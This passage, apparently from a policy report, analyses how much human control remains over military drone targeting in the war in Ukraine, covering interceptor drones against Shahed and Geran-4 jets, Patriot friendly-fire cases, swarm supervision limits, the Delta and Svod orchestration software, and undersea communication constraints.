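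Tracking is already largely automatic, and some interceptors can recognise a Shahed on camera and steer themselves onto it. Between those two steps, people still do most of the work of identifying hostile tracks and sending drones after them. An interceptor that attacks only the drone its operator has picked is semi-autonomous, like a strike drone with target lock.

### Production, price and share of kills

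Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and raised its production capacity eightfold in 2026, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. By January 2026 its troops were receiving more than 1,500 a day (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops now receive over 1,500 interceptor drones per day*). At that rate, they would receive about 550,000 in a year. The manufacturer SkyFall says it could build 50,000 of its P1-SUN model alone each month, though this figure is its capacity rather than its actual production.

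The P1-SUN costs about $3,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026*. General Cherry's rival Bullet costs $2,000 or less, according to Bryan-Low's *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones* (2026). The Security Council puts the success rate of interceptor missions above 60 per cent. If each mission uses one P1-SUN, a kill costs about $5,000, far less than a Shahed.

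By June 2026 interceptors were bringing down roughly half of incoming Shahed-type drones, up from about 10 per cent over the winter, according to an estimate by the defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors*. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026) credits one model, the Bullet, with shooting down 1,200 Shaheds in a month. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives a monthly total of more than 4,800 neutralised by all kinds of weapon. If the two months were similar, the Bullet may account for about a quarter of the total.

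Counts of interceptor kills are much less reliable than their precision suggests. Ukraine's then defence minister said interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones of all types in March alone, whereas *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) puts the figure at more than 3,500 by May. The larger count presumably includes the small reconnaissance drones that are common over the front. Results also vary widely between crews. Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* reports that more than half of some 300 air force interceptor crews in one analysis had not shot down any attack drones in 2026. A crew with plenty of interceptors will still shoot down no Shaheds if none fly nearby or if it gets no radar cue.

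### How much time a jet drone leaves

The older Shahed has a propeller and flies at about 185 kilometres an hour. The Geran-4, which Russia first used in May 2026, has a Chinese turbojet. It can manoeuvre at 300 to 400 kilometres an hour and accelerate to 500, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine exposes technology behind Russia's new jet-powered Shahed drone* (2026). SkyFall developed the P1-SUN JetKiller in response, which reaches 370 kilometres an hour and can fly for 15 minutes, according to the defence publisher Janes.

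Suppose that a radar beside a power station detects a drone 40 kilometres away, flying straight towards the station. The defenders want to destroy the drone at least 10 kilometres out, using a JetKiller launched from the station. Assume that confirming the track, passing it to the crew and launching take 90 seconds in total, though a well-drilled crew might be faster.

| | Propeller Shahed at 185 km/h | Geran-4 at 400 km/h | Geran-4 at 500 km/h |
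|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flies from 40 km to 10 km | 9 min 44 s | 4 min 30 s | 3 min 36 s |
| Interceptor flies out 10 km | 1 min 37 s | 1 min 37 s | 1 min 37 s |
| Confirming, cueing and launching | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Left for a human decision | 6 min 37 s | 1 min 23 s | 29 s |

An officer facing one propeller drone has time to telephone a colleague. Against a Geran-4 flying at 400 kilometres an hour, the officer has over a minute to decide, which is tight but workable. A rule guaranteeing people a full minute to decide could therefore be met at 400 kilometres an hour but not at 500. It would also fail if ten drones arrived together and the same officer had to judge them in turn, with about eight seconds for each.

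Software that decides instantly is one way to recover the time, but often not the best one. Using it to replace an officer who needs 30 seconds gains as much time as detecting the 400-kilometre-an-hour drone 3.3 kilometres farther away. If the radar first detects the drone at 20 kilometres, the drone reaches the 10-kilometre line in 90 seconds. The interceptor needs 97 seconds, so it would arrive too late even if the decision took no time. In that case the defenders need a radar further forward or another crew.

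Guns leave a crew far less time to decide, because their range is short. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of mobile fire groups, which shoot from trucks, from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Tripling a drone's speed would alone cut a minute to 20 seconds, so six seconds is probably a bad case in which the crew also gets a late warning. Six seconds is too short for anyone to weigh up a target, so the crew must have permission to fire before the drone appears.

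An interceptor has the least room for error at the end of its flight. Chasing the target from behind gives the pilot time to correct, but the interceptor usually needs to be at least 25 per cent faster than its target, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones*. It would need to fly at about 230 kilometres an hour to catch a propeller Shahed, and at 500 to catch a Geran-4 flying at 400. The JetKiller is much slower than 500, but SkyFall says it has still downed more than a dozen jet drones. The claim is believable because jet drones slow down when they manoeuvre and cannot hold top speed without running out of fuel.

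Meeting the drone head-on avoids a chase but leaves almost no time to aim. Marc Lange, who tests such systems, gives the example of a Geran-4 flying at 400 kilometres an hour and an interceptor at 250, which approach each other at 650 kilometres an hour, or about 180 metres a second. If the pilot first sees the drone at 500 metres, the interceptor hits or misses in under three seconds. In a quarter of a second, roughly a person's reaction time, the gap closes by 45 metres, and the Geran-4 is only 3.5 metres long. Lange thinks manual piloting is hopeless in these conditions, and the figures support his view. Onboard steering solves this part of the problem, and it can take over after a person has chosen the target.

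### Does each side push the other towards autonomy?

A common argument is that attackers and defenders push each other toward autonomy, and neither side can go back. Attackers fly faster, so defenders automate. Automated defences then stop any attacker that waits for instructions, so attackers become more autonomous. Oleksandr Saienko, a Ukrainian colonel and former brigade commander, makes the first half of this argument in an interview with Euromaidan Press. He says radars must detect targets sooner and command systems must classify them automatically, while operators get less time "until automation becomes a requirement".

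There is strong evidence that effective interceptors led Russia to use faster attack drones. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia developed the Geran-4 because interceptors were working. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* gives the same reason for the jet engine, and adds that Russia had to design a new airframe because the old one was too weak for the higher speed. In Adamowski's *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (2026), a manager at the Ukrainian company Grim Tech says that Russia now sends almost only jets against Kyiv because interceptors were stopping around 90 per cent of the older drones. Russia was not purely reacting, since jet-powered Shaheds appeared in Ukraine as early as January 2024, before interceptors mattered much. But air defences recorded only about 180 of them in all of 2025, whereas Russia launched about 1,500 in July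 2026 and more than 2,500 in August.

Russia's jet-powered drones were effective at first. Harasym and colleagues show that Ukraine stopped a shrinking share of Russian drones from June onwards, and they blame leaders who failed to anticipate the jets. By late October, Ukraine was intercepting nearly 60 per cent of Geran-4s, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*. By early December, it was shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, still called the remaining 20 per cent a "bloody awful situation".

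His complaint makes sense given how many jets Russia now launches. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got through in that week of November. Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the other drones, so Russia must have launched about 1,100 jets and 800 other drones. In April, a Ukrainian air force commander had put jets at only 15 to 20 per cent of the Shaheds.

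It is much less clear whether faster attackers have led to automated defenders. Ukraine plainly put speed and firepower first. Murdoch attributes the recovery to F-16 and Mirage fighters and mobile fire groups as well as interceptor drones, and President Zelensky said in late August that combat aircraft, which have human pilots, were the main defence against jets. Interceptor makers have mostly focused on speed, and are aiming for 450 to 700 kilometres an hour with new models. Automation may still have helped more than anyone can show, because the published interception rates do not separate kills made with automatic steering from those made with manual steering.

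Still faster drones may push defenders back to missiles. *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Russia's newest jet drone might reach 1,000 kilometres an hour and that a Ukrainian lawmaker wants missiles as well as interceptors against the fastest drones. At that speed, the drone in the example above would cover its 30 kilometres in 108 seconds. The JetKiller's flight takes 97 seconds, which leaves 11 for everything before launch. Automation can't make that interceptor a sensible weapon against such a drone, but a missile built to hit cruise missiles could engage it in much the same way.

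Lost connections could be a stronger reason than speed to add autonomy to air defence. Remote pilots need a connection to their interceptors, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warns that the disruptions threaten Ukraine's progress against jets. An interceptor that can finish its own attack would at least be able to continue if the connection failed in the last seconds.

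The weakest part of the argument is the claim that automated defenders then produce more autonomous attackers, because Russia responded to better defences by giving its Geran drones more human control. The first Gerans followed a programmed route to fixed coordinates and had no contact with anyone after launch. By early 2026, CSIS found, Gerans of all series carried mesh radios, and an operator could watch live video and redirect the drone in flight. To help Gerans survive interceptors, Russia has also changed their engines and tried decoy missiles and real air-to-air missiles on some of them.

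Russia has also added machine vision, in a version called the Geran-4 Seeker. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Flash explains features of Russian Shahed variant* reports an example from Beskrestnov in which a pilot selects a locomotive from about a kilometre away, and the drone continues the attack by itself even if a jammer on the train cuts the link. Euromaidan Press' *A $50 computer just flew Russia's newest jet drone* describes the same procedure in attacks on grain ships in July 2026. In both cases a pilot chooses the target, though press accounts sometimes describe the Seeker as finding and attacking targets without an operator. Its software is meant to complete an attack despite jamming, and automated interceptors had little influence on its development.

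*Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports, however, that Russia has put the same cameras and small computer on the Gerbera, which costs only $10,000. Beskrestnov also says the Seeker can recognise targets automatically, so Russia could stop having the pilot choose them. Lange expects video from present strikes to be used to train software for massed, nearly autonomous attacks. That forecast is reasonable, but at present the escalation is much more in speed than in autonomy.

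### The Phalanx and the Patriot

Navies faced attacks that left people little time to react long before Ukraine did. Since 1980, the US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to stop missiles that get past a ship's other defences. The gun reaches about 1.5 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, so a sailor makes the important decision earlier, by switching the gun to automatic. Its radar then searches for fast objects on a course that could hit the ship, and the gun fires at them, tracks its own shells and corrects its aim. The operator can order it to stop. The Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon with no general ability.

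When a person decides whether to turn on an automatic defence, either choice can cause harm. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not put its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target for it. The aircraft's two crew members ejected and survived.

The Patriot is a land-based missile system with a much longer range, and its mistakes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were worse. On 23 March, an American battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the battery's operators believed it was diving at them. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

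The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado blamed several failures. The software's criteria for identifying a radar-homing missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery was working alone because some of its communications equipment had not arrived, so it lacked the wider picture of what was in the air. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed. The battery's crew approved the shot, but it had about a minute to decide and little basis for refusing, and its training had taught it to react quickly and trust the system.

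The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about the Patriot as a whole in 2005. It found that identification worked poorly, that batteries shared too little information with other sensors, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft passing some 60 batteries, even a very low error rate was likely to cause deaths.

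Ordering human control was not enough to restore it, because the people in charge did not fully understand the automated process. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby after the first shootdown. When the false missile track appeared on 2 April, a commander ordered the crews to ready the launchers as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode, and it fired.

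The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training, and the Army changed its software and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the Army, argued in 2017 that the training still fell short. In his view, a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This is a serious problem for any tool-only limit that counts approvals, since the launch that destroyed the Tornado would have satisfied such a limit.

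### Whether an exemption for defence can stay narrow

Shooting down drones seems the easiest case for letting machines choose targets, because nobody is on board and delay can kill people on the ground. US policy exempts some local defences from its special review for autonomous weapons. A combination ban would permit a self-targeting interceptor because its software is narrow, but an autonomy ban that reserved target selection for people would need an exemption for it.

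Attack drones have no crew, but interceptor software could mistake a crewed aircraft for one. A propeller Shahed flies at about the speed of a light aircraft, and a Geran-4, at 500 kilometres an hour, is close to the speed of a turboprop airliner, so software cannot distinguish drones from crewed aircraft by speed alone. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, which makes automatic interception much safer there than it would be near a working airport. Even over Ukraine, interceptors must avoid friendly helicopters and fighters, and debris from a destroyed drone can hit people on the ground.

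The other difficulty is that interceptor guidance also works for attack, because the same target-lock software can follow a Shahed or a lorry. EurAsian Times reports that the Russian developer Kaysant makes both a strike drone that locks onto a target at 500 metres and pursues it even after losing its link, and an interceptor that flies at up to 380 kilometres an hour. Both launch from similar compact ports. Recognising objects on the ground is harder than spotting a drone against the sky, so a developer would have to retrain the model, but could keep the same camera, computer and steering.

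The Phalanx raised less of this worry because it is a heavy gun bolted to a ship, with a range of 1.5 kilometres, and could not easily be sent to attack lorries. A JetKiller can fly 30 kilometres, and its 500-gram payload limits the harm it can do to a tank, but not to a person or a car. An exemption for interceptors would therefore have to depend on their software and use. It could cover only targets in flight, inside a fixed area and for a limited time, and require a radar track before launch. These conditions are sensible for an army that wants to keep them, but outsiders would find it very hard to check compliance because a soldier could remove most of them with a software update.

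### The Pentagon's counter-drone orders

The United States has decided to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026 and released on 2 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon's chief information officer 30 days to review how units request radio frequencies and recommend a faster process. Officials must also create a single approval process for connecting tested systems to military networks, which should take days or weeks instead of months. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort, will keep shared technical data and hazard assessments so that each service doesn't have to start its safety reviews from scratch.

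Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), it directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser before they go to the Pentagon's lawyers.

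The orders keep safety and legal reviews in place and, as Vincent describes them, do not change who or what may decide to fire, but they do change the incentives of the people who approve the weapons. Much of this is reasonable, because a base under attack gains nothing from a six-month wait for a radio frequency, and shared test data could make reviews both better and quicker. But an official who wants more testing must now record the risk of withholding approval, and Vincent mentions no similar requirement to record the risk of granting it. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft had shown up in many training exercises before 2003 and that nobody had fixed it. Airliners and private aircraft fly over bases inside the United States, so an interceptor's ability to tell them from drones should be reviewed slowly, even if its radio licence is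 approved quickly.

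## Drone swarms and how many machines one person can control

CSIS counts three to six people on a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission to attack with a single first-person-view drone: a pilot for each drone taking part, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Armies would like one person to direct many drones instead.

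Field trials suggest that one person can send about a hundred robots to their tasks if software does the driving and flying. Judging many targets is much harder, and the best-known trials hardly tested it. But an army that wants people to keep judging each target may need only a handful of operators for a large swarm, rather than a pilot for every drone.

### Why large numbers call for automation

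Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures reported by the news outlet Hromadske. That is 20,000 a day. If a crew of four launches five a day, Russia would need 4,000 crews to launch them all, or 16,000 people, which a large army can find. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that 32 Russian universities train drone operators. Recruiters favour gamers and model-aircraft enthusiasts as well as drone pilots, and recruits get two months of specialist training.

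The number of drones in the air at once is therefore a stronger reason for automation than the yearly total. A crew can fly five drones in a day, but only one at a time. To bring 500 piloted drones to a target together, an attacker needs at least 500 pilots and 500 working radio links, even if the pilots share all the other staff.

Rapid growth in the number of missions adds to the strain on operators. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and more than 30,000 in October, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). An army that keeps one operator per machine must train operators as fast as missions increase or work its existing ones much harder.

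### The fan-out model

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can run the fan-out. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give a formula that simplifies to:

machines per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If each drone can operate unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can control seven. After attending to the first drone, the operator has 60 seconds to attend to the other six before the first needs attention again.

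Measured values of fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, tend to be small. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue, found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan for itself and 2.30 for one that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises experiments with simulated search robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *FleetScape* (2026) reports that inspection drones each needed a person about every 263 seconds, and that a manual takeover took 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interruption required a takeover, one person could look after about seven drones.

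One person can control far fewer drones if each kill needs a separate decision, because each interaction takes longer. Suppose that each drone has a possible target every time the operator turns to it, and that checking the target adds 30 seconds to the routine 10.

| Neglect time | Drones per person, routine attention only | Drones per person, with a strike decision each time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 7 | 2 |
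| 10 minutes | 61 | 16 |

Better autopilots lengthen the neglect time, which is how long a drone can operate without attention, but they don't shorten the 30 seconds an operator takes to decide on a strike. As the flying improves, these decisions take up a growing share of the operator's time. An army can then add operators, let them decide faster, or stop asking them about each target.

The formula also overestimates how many machines one person can control, because requests for attention bunch together in practice. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would occupy a shared operator for only 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. In the example with seven drones, suppose that each needs attention for 10 seconds in every 70, at random moments. About a third of the time none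 of them would need attention, and about a quarter of the time two or more would need it at once. A warehouse robot can wait for the operator, but a drone circling over an enemy position may be destroyed before the operator gets to it.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran some of the largest field tests in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Two teams sent small, cheap drones and wheeled robots into mock towns at army training grounds to gather intelligence and secure a target. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of the two people who took turns commanding one of the swarms at the final exercise in November 2021.

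The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The team had written a plan in phases beforehand. The commander started each phase and otherwise mostly assigned tasks, such as surveying a particular building. Software picked nearby robots with the right equipment, and each robot planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. Julie Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compares the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments to it.

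Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from signs such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, showed overload. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of mixed types.

The finding is impressive but narrower than it sounds, because both commanders had helped build the system and the hundred vehicles included simulated ones. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander deployed 74 real machines in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once, and reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. Overload in those 35 minutes was 16 per cent. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from average values in a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. This is a serious weakness because the job consists largely of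 looking.

The commanders struggled most when the automation failed. The longest period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came while one of them was trying to give orders to just 30 simulated vehicles through a faulty system. The other felt "red lined" while picking each vehicle by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, but the commander kept sending out robots and later said, "We were flying blind." A span of control measured when the systems work well can therefore drop sharply when they fail, and an enemy with jammers will try to cause such failures.

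OFFSET also made targets far too easy to recognise. Printed square codes stood for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs, and robots looked up the meaning of each code they read. Adams and colleagues accept that real recognition would bring errors and might add to the commander's work. Live video could help a person to check, but in earlier exercises it had been of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was short and robots kept losing contact. We can therefore learn a good deal from the study about sending robots to places, but very little about deciding whom they should attack.

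The other team, led by Northrop Grumman, reached a higher number. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. One opening plan used nine commands to send out every available machine. But the operator worked with a commander who chose the course of action, an engineer who monitored the machines' health, a field officer, eight or nine support staff and a network specialist. Counting the operator and these staff, the ratio was about 13 vehicles per person. Errors in sensing and positioning kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the swarm did mostly reconnaissance.

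In one run with 100 robots, that swarm detected 600 coded objects in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Many of the codes represented only signs or harmless objects, and most armies would not attack that many things so quickly. But if even one in ten had been a possible target, a single person doing nothing else would have had about 20 seconds for each.

People can still catch mistakes in swarms that are meant to run themselves. In another DARPA contest, held underground, each team could have only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need very little help. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places. The team then gave the supervisor more ways to step in, and had to improve the displays when the growing fleet greatly increased the supervisor's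 workload.

According to *GURU* (2026), one mission commander in DARPA's CODE programme supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. *GURU* recommends that people set the mission's purpose and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft coordinate their own movements. That division is sensible for flying, but once communications are lost, people can no longer handle exceptions or authorise new actions.

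### Swarms and salvos in the war in Ukraine

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as drones that exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. A hundred drones that follow programmed routes are a salvo, even if they arrive together. Between the two are drones that follow a synchronised plan without communicating with each other, so all their coordination is done in advance. These distinctions are more useful than the usage in news reports, which often call any large drone attack a swarm.

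By this test, Russia's mass Shahed attacks are salvos. They mix armed drones with decoys and vary routes and heights to overload the defence, but Militarnyi finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds divide up targets in flight. Ukraine's "Spider's Web" raid was not a swarm either. It used 117 FPV drones after 18 months of preparation, and it succeeded because of the planning. Both cases show that an army can attack with large numbers of drones without letting them make any decisions as a group.

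Russia's V2U drones come closer to being a swarm because they fly in formation, though this does not show that they divide targets among themselves. Ukraine has gone further in coordination. With Styx, made by the company Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and the target area. The drones can then divide scouting and attacking among themselves, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a command for each step. Militarnyi describes groups of three, eight or even 25 drones and says that neither side has combined this kind of autonomy with large numbers of drones.

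Group control is already saving labour outside combat strikes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that an assault battalion uses to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, though the ministry does not say how many drones are in a group or how much of the gain came from the software.

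Under the fan-out model, one person can manage seven drones if each flies alone for 20 minutes, needs three minutes of piloting at the end, and arrives at a different time. Launching the drones one by one staggers their arrivals. But an attack meant to overwhelm a defence needs its drones to arrive all at once, which makes it hardest for one person to approve each strike.

### Delta, Svod and the software above the drones

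A person or a program also has to decide which drone goes where. CSIS calls software that does this the orchestration layer. It combines sensor data, keeps drones out of each other's way and assigns tasks across a whole force. Ukraine, which fields about 400 types of drone, has orchestration software called Delta.

Delta began as a digital map that volunteers made for troops in eastern Ukraine. It now combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio traffic, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes Delta's parts, including one that identifies friendly drones, another that streams video, and a program called Avengers that searches the footage for enemy equipment. In September 2024, the defence ministry said that Avengers was finding about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week.

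A module called Mission Control is used to assign work. Drone crews enter their type of drone, launch site, route and task, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Mission Control*. Higher headquarters can use it to give units their own zones, manage flight paths and coordinate drones with jamming and air defence, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025). Ukraine ordered its use for all military drone operations at the end of January 2026, and within two months it was running in every corps, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

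People still do much of the work between detecting a target and attacking it. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) describe an attack they watched from an underground command post. A red frame on a drone's video highlighted a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer typed in the soldier's position, which put a marker on the map for every nearby unit to see, and three attack drones were flying within minutes. The first missed. The officer then sent the location and the video to drone teams from two other units so they could try.

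Delta has made such attacks much faster. An officer in another Ukrainian formation told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between a reported sighting and the first artillery fire had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Most of that gain probably comes from replacing chains of radio calls with a shared map, since officers still decide what to attack. The number of targets doesn't make human decisions impossible either. Ukraine's defence minister claimed in August 2025, according to Janes, that Delta helped to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. If 100 command posts shared them equally, each would consider about 20 a day, although real attacks come in bursts.

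Delta could nonetheless become far more autonomous without new types of drone. Software already finds vehicles in video, and many drones can finish an attack on a marked target. If a program sent each detection straight to the nearest available drone and marked the target for it, the officer would no longer have a role. CSIS expects orchestration software to do this soon and wants US policy to treat such software as a weapon system. Delta's US counterpart, Maven, was built for intelligence and targeting, and CSIS doubts it can easily expand to coordinate thousands of drones.

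Svod is Russia's counterpart to Delta and also brings intelligence and maps together for front-line commanders. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* leaves open whether Svod is new. An earlier system had poor data links, worked unevenly across units and could not withstand much jamming. In December 2025, the Russian defence minister called a trial of Svod successful and planned to extend the system to all groups of forces by September 2026, according to www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site. In August 2026, Méheut and Konovalova still described Russia as developing an equivalent to Delta. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, had warned that the timetable would depend on production, training and communications.

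Russian drone units already have a more modest tool, Glaz/Groza, which civilian developers built to turn drone footage into targeting data. CSIS says it has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Russian doctrine gives AI a supporting role and leaves formal authority with commanders. But UNITED24 Media, citing Forbes, says that Svod is partly meant to make up for a shortage of experienced junior officers. Inexperienced officers are the least able to tell when a recommendation is wrong, so their formal authority may give them little control in practice.

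Orchestration is also the part of a swarm most likely to conflict with a combination ban. Steering 25 drones around each other takes only narrow software, but interpreting radio intercepts, written reports and video together is a much broader job. Ukraine's defence ministry has built an AI assistant, SPECTR, that answers commanders' questions using Delta and other systems, and commanders will test it for planning attacks. Russian developers are adapting general-purpose models such as Qwen and Llama for military use, though CSIS found that their work on language was still early and experimental. An assistant that only answers questions remains a tool, but it would be much closer to what a combination ban forbids if it could also send out the drones.

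### Approving each strike or approving a group

Drone swarms do not necessarily end human control, because there are at least two arrangements between having a pilot for every drone and having no person involved.

In one kind of swarm, the drones fly and search by themselves, but each must send a picture of its target and wait for a person's approval. With 100 drones and 30 seconds for each decision, that is 50 minutes of work. If the drones can circle for ten minutes while they wait, five people can do it without a pause. Ten people, a tenth of the number needed to pilot all the drones, would have a minute for each decision. If every drone must strike within the same minute, however, the army needs 50 people, and if jamming cuts the links, nobody can approve the strikes. Individual approval is therefore practical for many swarm attacks, but not for the fastest ones or those deep inside jammed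 territory.

In the other arrangement, a commander approves the whole group's attack in advance. The order might allow ten drones to attack artillery in a certain wood for the next 20 minutes. Officers who order a barrage on a wood similarly do not choose each thing the shells will hit, but they know roughly where the shells will land because gunners aim them. The drones search for objects and may find the wrong ones. Like a Harpy sent to search for radars, such a group would normally break an autonomy ban but not a combination ban, as long as its software stayed narrow.

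How much a commander can know depends mainly on the limits in the order. Scouts can report what is in a wood now, but not what will be there later. If six civilian vehicles an hour use a track through the wood, an average of two will enter while a 20-minute order is in force, and 12 during a two-hour one. A smaller area or a shorter time reduces the risk to civilians. So does a narrower type of target, since far more civilian objects look like a lorry than a howitzer.

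The commander also needs to know how often the software is wrong. If each of 25 drones has a 5 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, and the errors are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one will. In practice the errors may not be independent, because 25 copies of one program might all mistake the same school bus for an army lorry, which 25 pilots probably would not. A swarm that reassigns targets after a miss could even send a second drone to attack the bus.

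A commander who approves a group without results from tests in similar terrain and weather and against similar decoys is guessing at these risks. With good results, the commander would be judging them, much as an artillery officer judges how widely shells will scatter. Even then, the approval covers the risk of the attack as a whole, not the particular people who turn out to be standing next to a target.

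## Undersea and space systems that lose contact with their operators

Armies in Ukraine lose contact with their drones when an enemy jams the link. In deep water, physics largely rules out continuous human control, though a vessel that is out of contact can often come up to request approval before it attacks. Radio reaches satellites well, so physics mostly does not prevent continuous control in space, though many people think it does. There, people run out of time to decide only when a weapon must hit something that gives no warning, such as a missile that has just left its silo.

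### Radio and sound in seawater

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it and loses its energy as heat. Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to 37 per cent. Space Academy, an Australian educational website, gives an approximate formula:

skin depth in metres = 500 ÷ √(conductivity × frequency)

Seawater has a conductivity of about 4 siemens per metre, which gives a skin depth of 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz, a very low radio frequency, and 2.5 centimetres at 100 megahertz, where FM stations broadcast. At a depth of 20 metres, which Space Academy takes as the probable limit for reception, even the 10-kilohertz signal retains only about a three-thousandth of its strength.

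The low radio frequencies that reach submerged submarines carry text slowly and cannot carry video. They also need enormous transmitters, so a submarine can receive messages from shore but cannot answer on the same band. Frequencies of 70 to 90 hertz reach deeper, but they carry so little information that navies have used them mainly to tell a submarine to come up for a longer message.

Sound travels much farther underwater than radio, at about 1,500 metres a second. Over 15 kilometres, a message and its reply take 20 seconds in total. A submarine moving at 10 knots covers only about 100 metres in that time, so the delay would rarely spoil an attack. The low data rate matters more. At 1,000 bits a second, a plausible rate over that distance, a 50-character report takes less than half a second to send, but a 50-kilobyte sonar image takes nearly seven minutes. An officer could therefore approve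 an attack in time but with very little evidence to judge it by.

Transmitting is also dangerous, because an enemy with underwater microphones can work out where the sound came from, and a submarine's main advantage is being hard to find. Navies therefore transmit rarely, even when their equipment would let them do so more often.

### Uncrewed submarines and their payloads

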